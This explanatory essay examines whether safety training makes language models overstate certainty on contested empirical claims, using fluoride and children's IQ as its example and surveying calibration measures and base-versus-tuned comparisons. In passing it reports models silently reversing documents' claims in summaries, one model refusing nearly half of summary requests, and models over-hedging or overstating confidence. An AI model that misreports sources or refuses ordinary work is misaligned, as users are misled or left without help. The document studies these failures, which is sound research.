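# Does safety training make language models overstate certainty on contested empirical claims?

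## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to be right?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tune these programs into assistants, and millions of people now ask them about medicine, science and the law. An assistant that repeats falsehoods can do harm, so developers train their models not to spread misinformation. But a model that learns to reject false claims firmly may also learn to speak too firmly for or against claims on which the evidence is still unsettled.

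One contested claim is that fluoride in tap water lowers children's intelligence. Many American towns add fluoride to their water to prevent tooth decay. In 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a US government body, linked lower IQ in children to water with more than twice the recommended amount, as ADA News' *National Toxicology Program releases fluoride exposure monograph* reports. Studies of ordinary levels disagree. A team led by John Robert Warren used a survey that has followed 10,317 Wisconsin high school seniors since 1957 and found no link between community fluoridation and childhood IQ or later mental functioning, according to the University of Minnesota's *Fluoride in drinking water does not harm children's IQ*. The survey suits the question because it contains both IQ scores and detailed residential histories, which the team's earlier work lacked, according to Science News' *Fluoride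 in U.S. drinking water does not reduce IQ*.

Then, in August 2026, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) described a study of mothers who had lived, while pregnant, where fluoride was near or above the recommended level. The higher the fluoride level, the lower their children tended to score on tests of fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). The study was observational, so it cannot prove that fluoride caused the difference (HealthDay, *Study raises new questions about fluoride exposure during pregnancy*, 2026). The two results also don't flatly contradict each other, because the Wisconsin findings mostly concern exposure in childhood and the newer ones concern exposure in the womb. People who finished high school in 1957, as the Wisconsin participants did, were born around 1939, before any American city added fluoride to its water.

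Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether fluoridated water lowers children's IQ. It might reply, "No. Decades of research show that fluoridated water is safe for children's brains, and claims to the contrary are misinformation." This is false certainty, which means presenting an open question as settled. A flat "yes" would be the same error.

A reply that matches the evidence could be: "Fluoride in ordinary American tap water probably doesn't lower a child's IQ. A study of more than 10,000 people found no link. The effect of exposure before birth is less clear. A 2026 study found lower reasoning scores where fluoride was near the recommended level, but it cannot show that fluoride was the cause."

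Or the assistant might write: "This is a complex topic. Some studies suggest there may be effects, while others do not. More research is needed, and you may wish to consult a health professional." All of this is true, but the parent learns nothing from it. The reply is almost all hedges (words and phrases that mark uncertainty) and would fit nearly any medical question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, treat hedging on everything as a failure of calibration, just like always being sure. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true.

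### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as a web page might. Post-training is all the tuning that comes afterwards. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the usual steps in more detail than most reports do.

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning. They show the model prompts with example answers and adjust it to make such answers more probable. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.15 million prompts this way.

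Preference training comes next, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In the older form of this method, developers use such comparisons to train a reward model to score answers, and those scores guide the main model's training. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. Olmo 3's developers made many of their pairs by taking a large model's answer as the better one and a much smaller model's answer as the worse. Such pairs don't show why one answer is better, so a model can learn tone along with substance.

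The last step in training Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. There is no such program for checking claims about the effects of fluoride exposure before birth.

The order of training stages varies. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with eight stages, none of which is a safety stage. It puts checkable tasks early and preference training last, because a reward that rests on judgement is easier for a model to game.

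Safety training, the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful output, including misinformation, is usually mixed into the other stages. In *Olmo 3*, three safety datasets supply about 5% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning and about 10% of those for preference training. Data that nobody labelled as safety data can also change safety behaviour. When the developers gave their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model a longer run of reinforcement learning, on material such as maths, code and general chat, its score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. A comparison between a base model and the finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of all this training. Most developers publish much less detail than this, and Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of post-training tend to leave out details another team would need.

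The worry depends on how models generalize from safety examples. Suppose many of these examples involve plainly false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, and the preferred answer is always a firm correction. A model may learn each correction separately, but it may also learn to firmly deny anything that resembles health misinformation, including the contested claim that fluoride harms the brain. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a related mechanism for a different fault, in which models alter claims without saying so when they summarize documents. They suggest that preference training penalizes a model heavily for passing on a bad claim and only lightly for misreporting the document. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything similar happens to a model's stated certainty.

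### Settled facts, contested claims and questions of value

A contested empirical claim is a factual claim on which informed experts disagree or the evidence is weak. One example is the claim that drinking ordinary fluoridated tap water during pregnancy lowers a child's reasoning scores. It is a settled fact, however, that fluoride protects teeth against decay, and an assistant that presented this as an open question would create false balance. Whether a town should fluoridate its water is a question of value as well as fact, because someone who knew every relevant fact would still have to weigh fewer cavities against the wishes of residents who want nothing added to their water.

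Public argument is a poor guide to which claims are contested in this sense. People argue about evolution, where the evidence is one-sided, while many claims in nutrition and archaeology are unresolved but cause little public dispute. Wording also matters, because one question can cover several claims. "Does fluoride lower IQ?" could refer to high doses, ordinary doses in childhood, or ordinary doses in the womb, and a fair answer for one of these is wrong for another. A claim's status can also change. The US Environmental Protection Agency has begun a new assessment of fluoride's health effects and released its protocol, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*.

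The worry applies only to contested empirical claims. A model can state a settled finding flatly, such as that fluoride protects teeth, without overstating its certainty. It can also decline to take a side on a policy question, such as whether a town should fluoridate its water, without withholding evidence. A developer's behaviour policy, its written account of how its models should act, can reasonably ask models to treat settled findings, contested claims and policy questions differently.

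### Internal confidence and confident wording

A model's certainty can show up in three places, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating them as interchangeable. The first is the probabilities the model computes for its next words. If a quiz offers options A to D and the model puts 0.9 on B, that number is its internal confidence. The second is verbalized confidence, the figure the model gives when asked, such as "80% sure". The third is behaviour, meaning whether the model hedges, refuses, or states a claim outright. Users normally see only the text, so they encounter the answer's assertiveness, which is how certain it sounds regardless of the probability behind it.

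Safety training could make a model overstate certainty in two ways. It could change the model's wording without changing its estimate, so that the model assigns a claim a 60% probability but still writes "it is well established that". Or it could raise the estimate itself from 60% to 95%, in which case softer wording would only hide the error. The two problems probably need different fixes.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied only the wording of models' answers. They put 142 factual questions to five open models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right (24.7% against 11.1%), but the difference helps a reader very little. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a reader relying on hedges would identify the wrong one about 56%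 of the time, counting ties as coin tosses. Most of the errors were plain statements, and only 2.1% used words like "definitely". The service that ran the models returned no probabilities, so these data can't show whether the models were internally unsure. The questions also had known answers, whereas disputed claims have no answer key, which makes even scoring the answers difficult.

### Four claims and a rival

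The worry combines four claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

1. Post-training raises a model's confidence beyond its accuracy.
2. Safety data contributes to this, apart from whatever the other data does.
3. The effect is larger on sensitive contested topics, such as vaccines or climate, than on contested topics that few people care about.
4. The overstatement leans towards official or consensus positions.

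Testing whether post-training inflates confidence requires a base model, its tuned version and questions with known answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran this comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open models and multiple-choice exam questions. They found the tuned versions more accurate but clearly worse calibrated. Developers could add a great deal to this evidence but mostly don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

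Ordinary training could explain why a model is overconfident after tuning, so overconfidence alone does not implicate safety data. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters like polished, comprehensive answers and rate "I don't know" lower, so training on their preferences rewards confident fluency. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame training and testing procedures that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Both pressures would affect a model that had never seen a safety example. To isolate the effect of safety data, researchers have to train the same base model with and without it and compare how certain the two versions are.

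Zahraei and colleagues used the public pipeline behind the Tülu 3 models to train a model with and without safety data. The model trained without it summarized safety-related documents more faithfully. But they measured whether a summary reports a document's claim as written, and a model can misreport a claim without overstating its certainty. Their design is right for testing the claim about safety data, but a study would still have to measure certainty directly.

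Testing whether safety training has a larger effect on sensitive topics requires matched questions. A model might sound surer about fluoride than about an obscure dispute over pottery because its training text contained far more about fluoride. A fair test would pair topics that have similarly strong evidence and differ only in sensitivity. Zahraei and colleagues report one finding that counts mildly against the claim. On frontier science, where models had no firm beliefs, agreement or disagreement with a document made almost no difference to how faithfully the models reported it. If overstatement works the same way, it may not affect truly open questions, but it may still affect contested claims that resemble debunked ones.

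Agreeing with official positions is usually correct and is not evidence of a fault. Cases where an official position is firmer than the evidence, or where official bodies differ, are more informative. Fluoride is a plausible example. ADA News reports that the American Dental Association continued to endorse community fluoridation as safe after the government review. The environmental regulator is still making its assessment. A model that turns the endorsement into "there is no risk" has made an error that favors the official position. To show that a model leans toward official positions, though, researchers would also have to count its errors in the other direction, because a model that exaggerated the dangers of fluoride just as often would be badly overconfident but have no lean.

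A rival prediction is that safety training makes models hedge or refuse too much. Its mechanism is equally plausible, since many safety examples teach a model to decline a request or attach a warning. Zahraei and colleagues collected summaries that suggest the correct prediction may depend on the model. On safety-related documents whose claims conflicted with the models' training, a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did that in 1.3% and refused to write the summary in 46.6%.

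A single answer can be both overstated and too cautious, as in this example: "Fluoridated water does not affect IQ, but please speak to your dentist if you have concerns." A researcher who counted caveats would score this answer as hedged, but its only caveat is about what the reader should do next. The answer expresses no doubt about the claim that fluoridated water doesn't affect IQ.

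## How can overstated certainty be measured when the right answer is disputed?

Researchers designed the usual measures of certainty for questions with known answers. These measures fail on disputed claims, and how they fail shows what a replacement would need.

### Scoring confidence when the answer is known

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by how confident the model was, then take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

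The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
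| 90% | 100 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| All | 200 | 130 | ECE = 0.10 | Brier score = 0.245 |

In the 90% row, each right answer gets a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one gets 0.9² = 0.81, so the average penalty is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. The same calculation applies to the 60% row.

A reliability diagram plots the table's figures with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side, so a perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence. This model has one point on the diagonal, at 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, and one well below it, at 90% confidence and 70% accuracy.

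The ECE alone can't show whether a model overstates certainty, because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. A model that claimed 50% and was right 70% of the time would get the same 0.20 for that bin. Measuring overstatement requires the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which here is 75% − 65% = 10 points.

Confidence levels can also be uninformative when ECE is low. If the model had said 65% every time, its ECE would be zero, since it got 130 of 200 right, but a reader couldn't tell which answers to trust. Statisticians detect this by splitting the Brier score into calibration error, minus resolution (how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones), plus a term that depends only on the overall share of right answers. With the model's actual confidence levels, that is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. The resolution is tiny because the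 model was right only slightly more often when it said 90% than when it said 60%.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that the stated confidence of small Qwen models looked well calibrated mainly because it stayed near the average success rate. On 842 questions, stated confidence had about half the expected calibration error (ECE) of a score based on repeated sampling (0.037 against 0.070), but it also had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). ECE also depends on the number of bins. A third signal, read from the models' internal states, had an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

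Another advantage of the Brier score is that a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually assigns. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses it to rank 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a developer can't infer good calibration from high accuracy.

### Four ways to read a model's certainty

Calculating all these scores requires a confidence figure for each answer. Researchers can get it from the model's answer probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, a confidence figure in its response, or the assertiveness of its prose.

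Answer probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's certainty. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read them off the option letters. They are harder to measure in free text, because a model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "fluoride is safe" and "there is no danger from fluoride", and the probability is spread across all of them. Many commercial systems also don't show these probabilities.

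A researcher can measure agreement by asking the same question perhaps ten times and checking how often the answers match. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such scores usually compare meanings, since different wordings can mean the same thing. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten runs and measures only stability, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. If safety training had taught a model one stock denial, its answers would agree almost perfectly whatever the evidence.

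Measured certainty also depends on the formula used to calculate it. Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, had GPT-4 rate political statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), ten times each. Of the six formulas they tried for turning the ratings into a certainty score, the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.139, averaged each rating's distance from 50. But under that formula, a model that answered 0 five times and 100 five times would count as completely certain. GPT-4's stated confidence alone had an ECE of 0.260 at best, and combining the two measures lowered it to 0.076.

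Verbalized confidence is easy to collect from any system, but it depends on how one asks. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The three measures barely correlated (between −0.07 and 0.25). Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure, yet the models passed in 27% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more. These models had at most seven billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) lists the same concern among its limitations, that the stated figure may be learned rhetoric.

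Scoring assertiveness requires translating words into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual ways to do this, such as having people assign values to phrases, learning the values from a small set of scored answers, or asking another model. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used human ratings of hedged expressions to build a small tool that converts hedges into scores. A scale based on human ratings may still not reflect what a model means by a phrase, because *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found that models attach quite different numbers to such words than people do. But the human scale is the right one for judging whether models mislead readers.

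A model's hedges can indicate how likely its answers are to be right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) looked at claims that models presented as their own knowledge. A Qwen model was right 80% of the time when it wrote something like "I am confident", 42% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28% with "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers contained no such wording, so hedges couldn't help readers judge most of its answers. Those answers were right 59% of the time. Hedges that nobody asks for seem to be less informative. Sadi and colleagues found that wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3% of the time when the question was missing a detail and 22.3% of the time when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance.

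The four readings disagree because training can change one without changing the others. A model may compute a probability of 0.6, give the same answer in nine samples out of ten, state 95% confidence because confident numbers are common in its training data, and write a paragraph with no hedges. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in 30 models and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. The correlation is low partly because both numbers often bunch near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate.

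Researchers have not agreed on the best way to measure a model's confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reach opposite conclusions and shows that the ranking of these measures can change with the evaluation method, even when the answers are identical. So a finding that safety training raises stated confidence would not show that it also makes prose more assertive, or vice versa.

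### Comparing a model's wording with its own certainty

Comparing a model's wording with its own probability estimate is useful for disputed claims because it needs no answer key. If a model gives a claim a 60% probability and writes "it is well established", the wording overstates the model's estimate whether or not the claim is true. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a score of this kind, which equals 1 when the decisiveness of the wording matches the model's confidence exactly and 0.5 when the two are unrelated.

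In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this gap. They first needed a way to score assertiveness, so they collected 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments, scientific writing and arguments by language models, and had 14 people rate how assertive each one sounded. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the ratings. Its squared error was less than half that of earlier scorers. The gain was smaller on kinds of text it had not seen in training, where its average error was 1.08, against 1.71 for an older scorer.

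Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 judge political statements true or false and explain its verdicts. The correlation between GPT-4's certainty in each verdict and the assertiveness of its explanation was only 0.3.

That correlation is weak, but the "internal certainty" in this comparison was also GPT-4's own statement of its certainty when asked, rescaled by the researchers using statements with known labels. The study compared two kinds of output and did not examine the model's probabilities. A correlation also shows only whether the wording gets firmer as certainty rises. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a model could have a correlation of 1 and still sound too sure about everything.

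They also asked 467 Americans to rate explanations, some of which GPT-4o had rewritten to sound more or less assertive. The scorer's ratings correlated with people's at close to 0.6 overall, but at only 0.05 among the explanations rewritten to sound less assertive. So the scorer may be least reliable on cautious prose, which is the kind a study of contested claims needs it to rate. In the survey data, certainty was almost uncorrelated with how assertive the wording was (about 0.06). I put little weight on that number, since the rewriting changed the wording but not the certainty.

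### Why ordinary calibration fails on contested claims

Comparing readings can show that a model's wording expresses more certainty than its estimate, but not whether the estimate itself is too high. The ECE and the Brier score can help detect that, but calculating them requires knowing which claims are true, and nobody knows this for contested claims.

Counting the majority view as correct makes expected calibration error (ECE) misleading, as Baan, Aziz and colleagues showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). Suppose that on every claim in a test, 60 of 100 experts say yes and 40 say no. A model that reports 60% matches the experts exactly, but because the majority answer always counts as right, the model is scored as underconfident, with an ECE of 0.40. A model that reports 100% gets a perfect score. Baan and colleagues found the same problem on a language task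 with 100 human votes per item, where a hypothetical classifier that reproduced the votes exactly had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier.

Correcting a model's confidence against majority labels can make it more overconfident. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a toy dataset in which the labels for one group of items split 70 to 30. A standard correction cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority label from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the full split.

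A bad score on disputed items is therefore hard to interpret. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated grading, Claude Haiku's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.051 where the human graders were unanimous and 0.209 where they split two to one. Some of that increase may be overconfidence, and some may be reasonable doubt that counts as error when answers are scored against the majority label.

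Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the full distribution of human answers. If experts split 60 to 40 between two answers and the model assigns them 95% and 5%, the distance is 0.35. This works well for their task, where the goal is to predict human judgement, but less well for contested empirical claims. Whether fluoride exposure before birth lowers reasoning scores, for example, doesn't depend on how many toxicologists think it does.

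Expert disagreement is also different from weak evidence. Researchers can disagree despite plentiful evidence if they trust different methods, and they can agree that the evidence is poor. Suppose fifty researchers put a claim at 90% and fifty put it at 10%, while in another field all hundred put a claim at 50%. The average is 50% in both fields, so a single percentage can't distinguish them. A fair answer about the divided field would describe the two camps and their reasons, while a fair answer about the other would say that the evidence is too thin to tell.

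### Substitutes for an answer key

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, rates the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) separately from the agreement about it (low, medium or high). It combines the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses a different scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Researchers can test models against these judgements using ClimateX, a collection of IPCC statements with their confidence labels.

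In medicine, many guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results, and can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

Such ratings are probably the best available check on wording. A model that writes "it is established" about a finding with low GRADE certainty has overstated it. But the ratings don't fit the ECE formula, because "medium confidence" is not a percentage, and the IPCC tells its authors not to treat it as one. A model that flatly denies a low-rated claim makes the same kind of error as one that flatly asserts it, because a low rating doesn't mean the claim is probably false. The ratings also can't be used to test whether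 a model leans towards official positions, because official bodies issue them, and a model that echoed every IPCC rating would score perfectly even where the IPCC was wrong.

Expert surveys can cover questions that no panel has rated. For the reason above, they should ask each expert for a probability and a judgement of the evidence, not just a yes or no. The result can depend on which experts are chosen, since dentists and toxicologists may see fluoride differently. Cost is another obstacle, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Tao, Luo and colleagues found that one human label per item, across many items, corrected a model about as well as the full spread of labels. A survey with few experts per claim might therefore be enough for an overall calibration score, but it would provide little information about any single claim.

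A model's confidence in a disputed claim can be checked once the dispute is settled. A researcher could record a model's confidence in a few hundred unresolved claims, wait for decisive studies, and compute an ordinary Brier score. The wait is hard to avoid because testing a current model on old disputes fails if its training text already contains the outcome. The test needs many claims because a single claim that turns out false doesn't show that 70% confidence in it was too high. The sample would also lean towards questions that a decisive study can answer, and many contested claims in nutrition or history may never be settled.

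Researchers can compare a model's summary with its source text, which avoids having to decide what is true. For example, they can give the model a paper that says a treatment "may reduce" symptoms and check whether the summary says that it "reduces" them. They judge the summary against the paper's wording, so the test works on any topic and needs no panel. But papers overstate their findings too, and a faithful summary of an overconfident paper would pass. The test also can't cover what a model says from memory, such as its answer to a parent's question about fluoride.

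### Searching for topics where the hedges disappear

All these substitutes start from a list of claims that somebody chose. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for topics. In one task, a Gemini model looked for subjects on which GPT-4o mini states contested claims without hedging. It proposed a topic and wrote natural questions about it, along the lines of "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" A program then counted an answer as unhedged if it contained no words from a list of hedging words.

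A search like this will find some topics that look unhedged by chance if it tests enough of them. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, is designed to keep the false discovery rate (the expected share of reported findings that are false) at or below 10%.

For each topic, DISCO tests whether more than 33% of answers lack hedges, using batches of 20 questions. It treats each batch as a bet against the assumption that the true rate is only 33%. The stake starts at $1 and grows when results would be unlikely under that assumption. With one setting of the formula, a batch result that would occur 1% of the time by chance multiplies the stake by 5, so two such batches turn $1 into $25. At the end, DISCO reports the topics with the largest winnings. Under the basic version of the rule, if it has tested 20 topics, it can report ten only if each has reached $20, and a single one only if it has reached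 $200.

With 600 questions per search, DISCO reported about 12 topics on average. A fresh copy of the searching model then tested each topic with about 100 new questions and confirmed nearly all of them (11.7), and the estimated false discovery rate was 0.01. When a model instead explored freely and reported its impressions, it produced an average of 7.5 topics, of which 6.2 were confirmed. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own behaviour also led to 7.5 topics, but on average fewer than one was confirmed.

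These results show that the pattern is repeatable, but not that GPT-4o mini overstates the evidence. The 33% threshold comes from an assumption in the searching model's instructions that a well-calibrated model hedges on contested topics at least 67% of the time. A different assumption would give a different list. The searching model also determines which topics count as contested. If it misclassifies a settled topic as contested, a correct answer without hedging would count as overconfident, and a second test by the same model would repeat the mistake. The search looks only for missing hedges, so it would never report a topic on which GPT-4o mini hedges too much.

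The audit covered one finished model. Researchers could test the effect of safety training by running the same search on versions trained with and without safety data and comparing the lists.

### Word lists and model judges

In that audit, an answer counted as hedged if it contained even one hedge. A long answer can therefore count as hedged because of a single "may" in an aside, while a short one with the same content would not.

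Word lists also differ a great deal. The list in *Who Flips?* (2026) includes "however", "but" and "while", and the program matches them even inside longer words, so "distribution" would count as a hedge because it contains "but". A list for medical notes, in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), has 536 terms. Reviewers judged 104 of them neutral and judged that another 46, such as "definitely", signal more certainty. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts only words such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", matches them as whole words, and ignores any that closely follow a "not" or other negation.

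Even a strict list of hedging words doesn't show what a hedge applies to, so a search using the list would classify "It might surprise you that fluoride is harmless" as hedged. The search would also miss "Studies of this question contradict one another", which expresses doubt without using any listed word.

A language model can read the whole sentence, so researchers often use one as a judge. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses three models as stand-ins for human readers. Each model rates every answer three times for how confident it sounds, and the paper checks these ratings against a set of human ratings. Model judges do well at marking answers right or wrong. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), two people and two models agreed closely about which answers were correct, scoring 0.814 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

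*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model judges were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, while human judges were almost unaffected. The models in that study are now old, but newer judges are worth checking for the same bias.

A more serious problem with contested claims is that a model used as a judge may assign the same "probably" a different number depending on which side of the dispute the statement supports. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models interpreted probability words much as people do, except that their interpretations shifted with how plausible they already found the statement. If the judge has also had safety training similar to that of the model it scores, both may favor the same side, and the results would not show this shared bias.

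As a precaution, researchers can replace the claim with a placeholder, so that the judge rates only the wording, as in "it is well established that X." This removes context that sometimes matters. Researchers can also have people rate a sample of answers from both sides of each dispute, then check whether the judge's errors favor one side.

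## Are base models better calibrated than their tuned versions?

Base models are usually better calibrated than their tuned versions on questions with known answers. A base model's confidence tends to match its accuracy, while the tuned version's confidence tends to be too high. Researchers have found this in several model families since 2022, though with exceptions, and fairly simple adjustments can correct part of the overconfidence.

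### Early findings and the temperature adjustment

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured the probabilities that Anthropic's base models assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions. The largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. But replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

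A side experiment tested a version of the model tuned to be helpful and harmless with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's preferences between answers. The tuned version looked very poorly calibrated, but a simple adjustment largely fixed this.

The adjustment divides the raw score that a model computes for each possible next word by a number called the temperature, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With temperature T, each original probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model puts 95% on one option and 5% on the other, a ratio of 19 to 1. At a temperature of 2.5, the ratio shrinks to 19^0.4, or about 3.2 to 1, so the 95% becomes roughly 76%. The most likely option is still the same, so the model's chosen answers and its accuracy don't change.

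Setting the temperature to 2.5 improved the tuned model's calibration on three different tests. This suggests that tuning had mostly made the model's confidence more extreme, and that the answers it was less sure of were still more likely to be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct. Their model was trained for both harmlessness and helpfulness, and they did not test the two separately.

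OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same pattern. On part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

One temperature may not suit every answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, so their method predicts a separate temperature for each word or word fragment. It improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

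Changing the temperature also does little to change how certain an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that even at the maximum temperature, models produced phrases that signal certainty more readily than phrases that signal doubt. A developer could therefore correct the probability behind an answer about fluoride without making the answer sound any less sure.

### Asking a tuned model how sure it is

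If tuning distorts a model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence might be a better guide to whether its answers are correct. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* on five tuned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. The researchers had no access to these probabilities for most of the models, so they estimated them from agreement among ten sampled answers and compared the estimates with stated confidence.

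GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 on trivia questions, compared with 0.078 for the sampled probabilities. On science exam questions the difference was small (0.201 compared with 0.219), but the error for stated confidence fell to 0.056 when GPT-4 had to give four possible answers with a probability for each. People also become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

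Stated confidence was not always better calibrated than sampled probabilities. Claude 1's was worse on the science questions (0.265 against 0.216), and Llama 2's was better on some measures but not on others. These results also don't show that tuning improves stated confidence, because Tian and colleagues did not ask base models to state theirs.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU questions. When asked for a percentage, the base models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39, and the tuned versions, in their usual chat format, had 0.61. Both figures are far worse than GPT-4's, partly because Tian and colleagues asked about a model's best guess, while these models had to rate all four options one at a time. A model that rated every option at 80% would do very badly on this task even if it always picked the right one.

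### Six pairs of models, with and without the chat format

In their main comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used answer probabilities from a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. People normally use tuned models through a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. Earlier comparisons had given this format only to the tuned models, so the format could have caused some of the difference in calibration. To test this, the researchers also gave the tuned models the plain prompt that the base models received.

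| Model | Base, plain prompt (ECE) | Tuned, plain prompt (ECE) | Tuned, chat format (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The paper gives the average increase in error as 13.1% from tuning and a further 2.7% from the chat format, but these are absolute differences on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning roughly triples the error. It accounts for about five-sixths of the total rise, and the chat format accounts for the rest.

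The size of the effect varies greatly between models. The larger Llama model's error roughly doubled after tuning, while the smaller Gemma model's rose about sevenfold. The tuned Gemma model answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its error of 0.42 is about what it would have been if the model had been certain of every answer. Whether a model was tuned can't by itself explain differences this large, so the developer's tuning recipe or the base model must also matter a great deal.

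### More confidence in answers presented as the model's own

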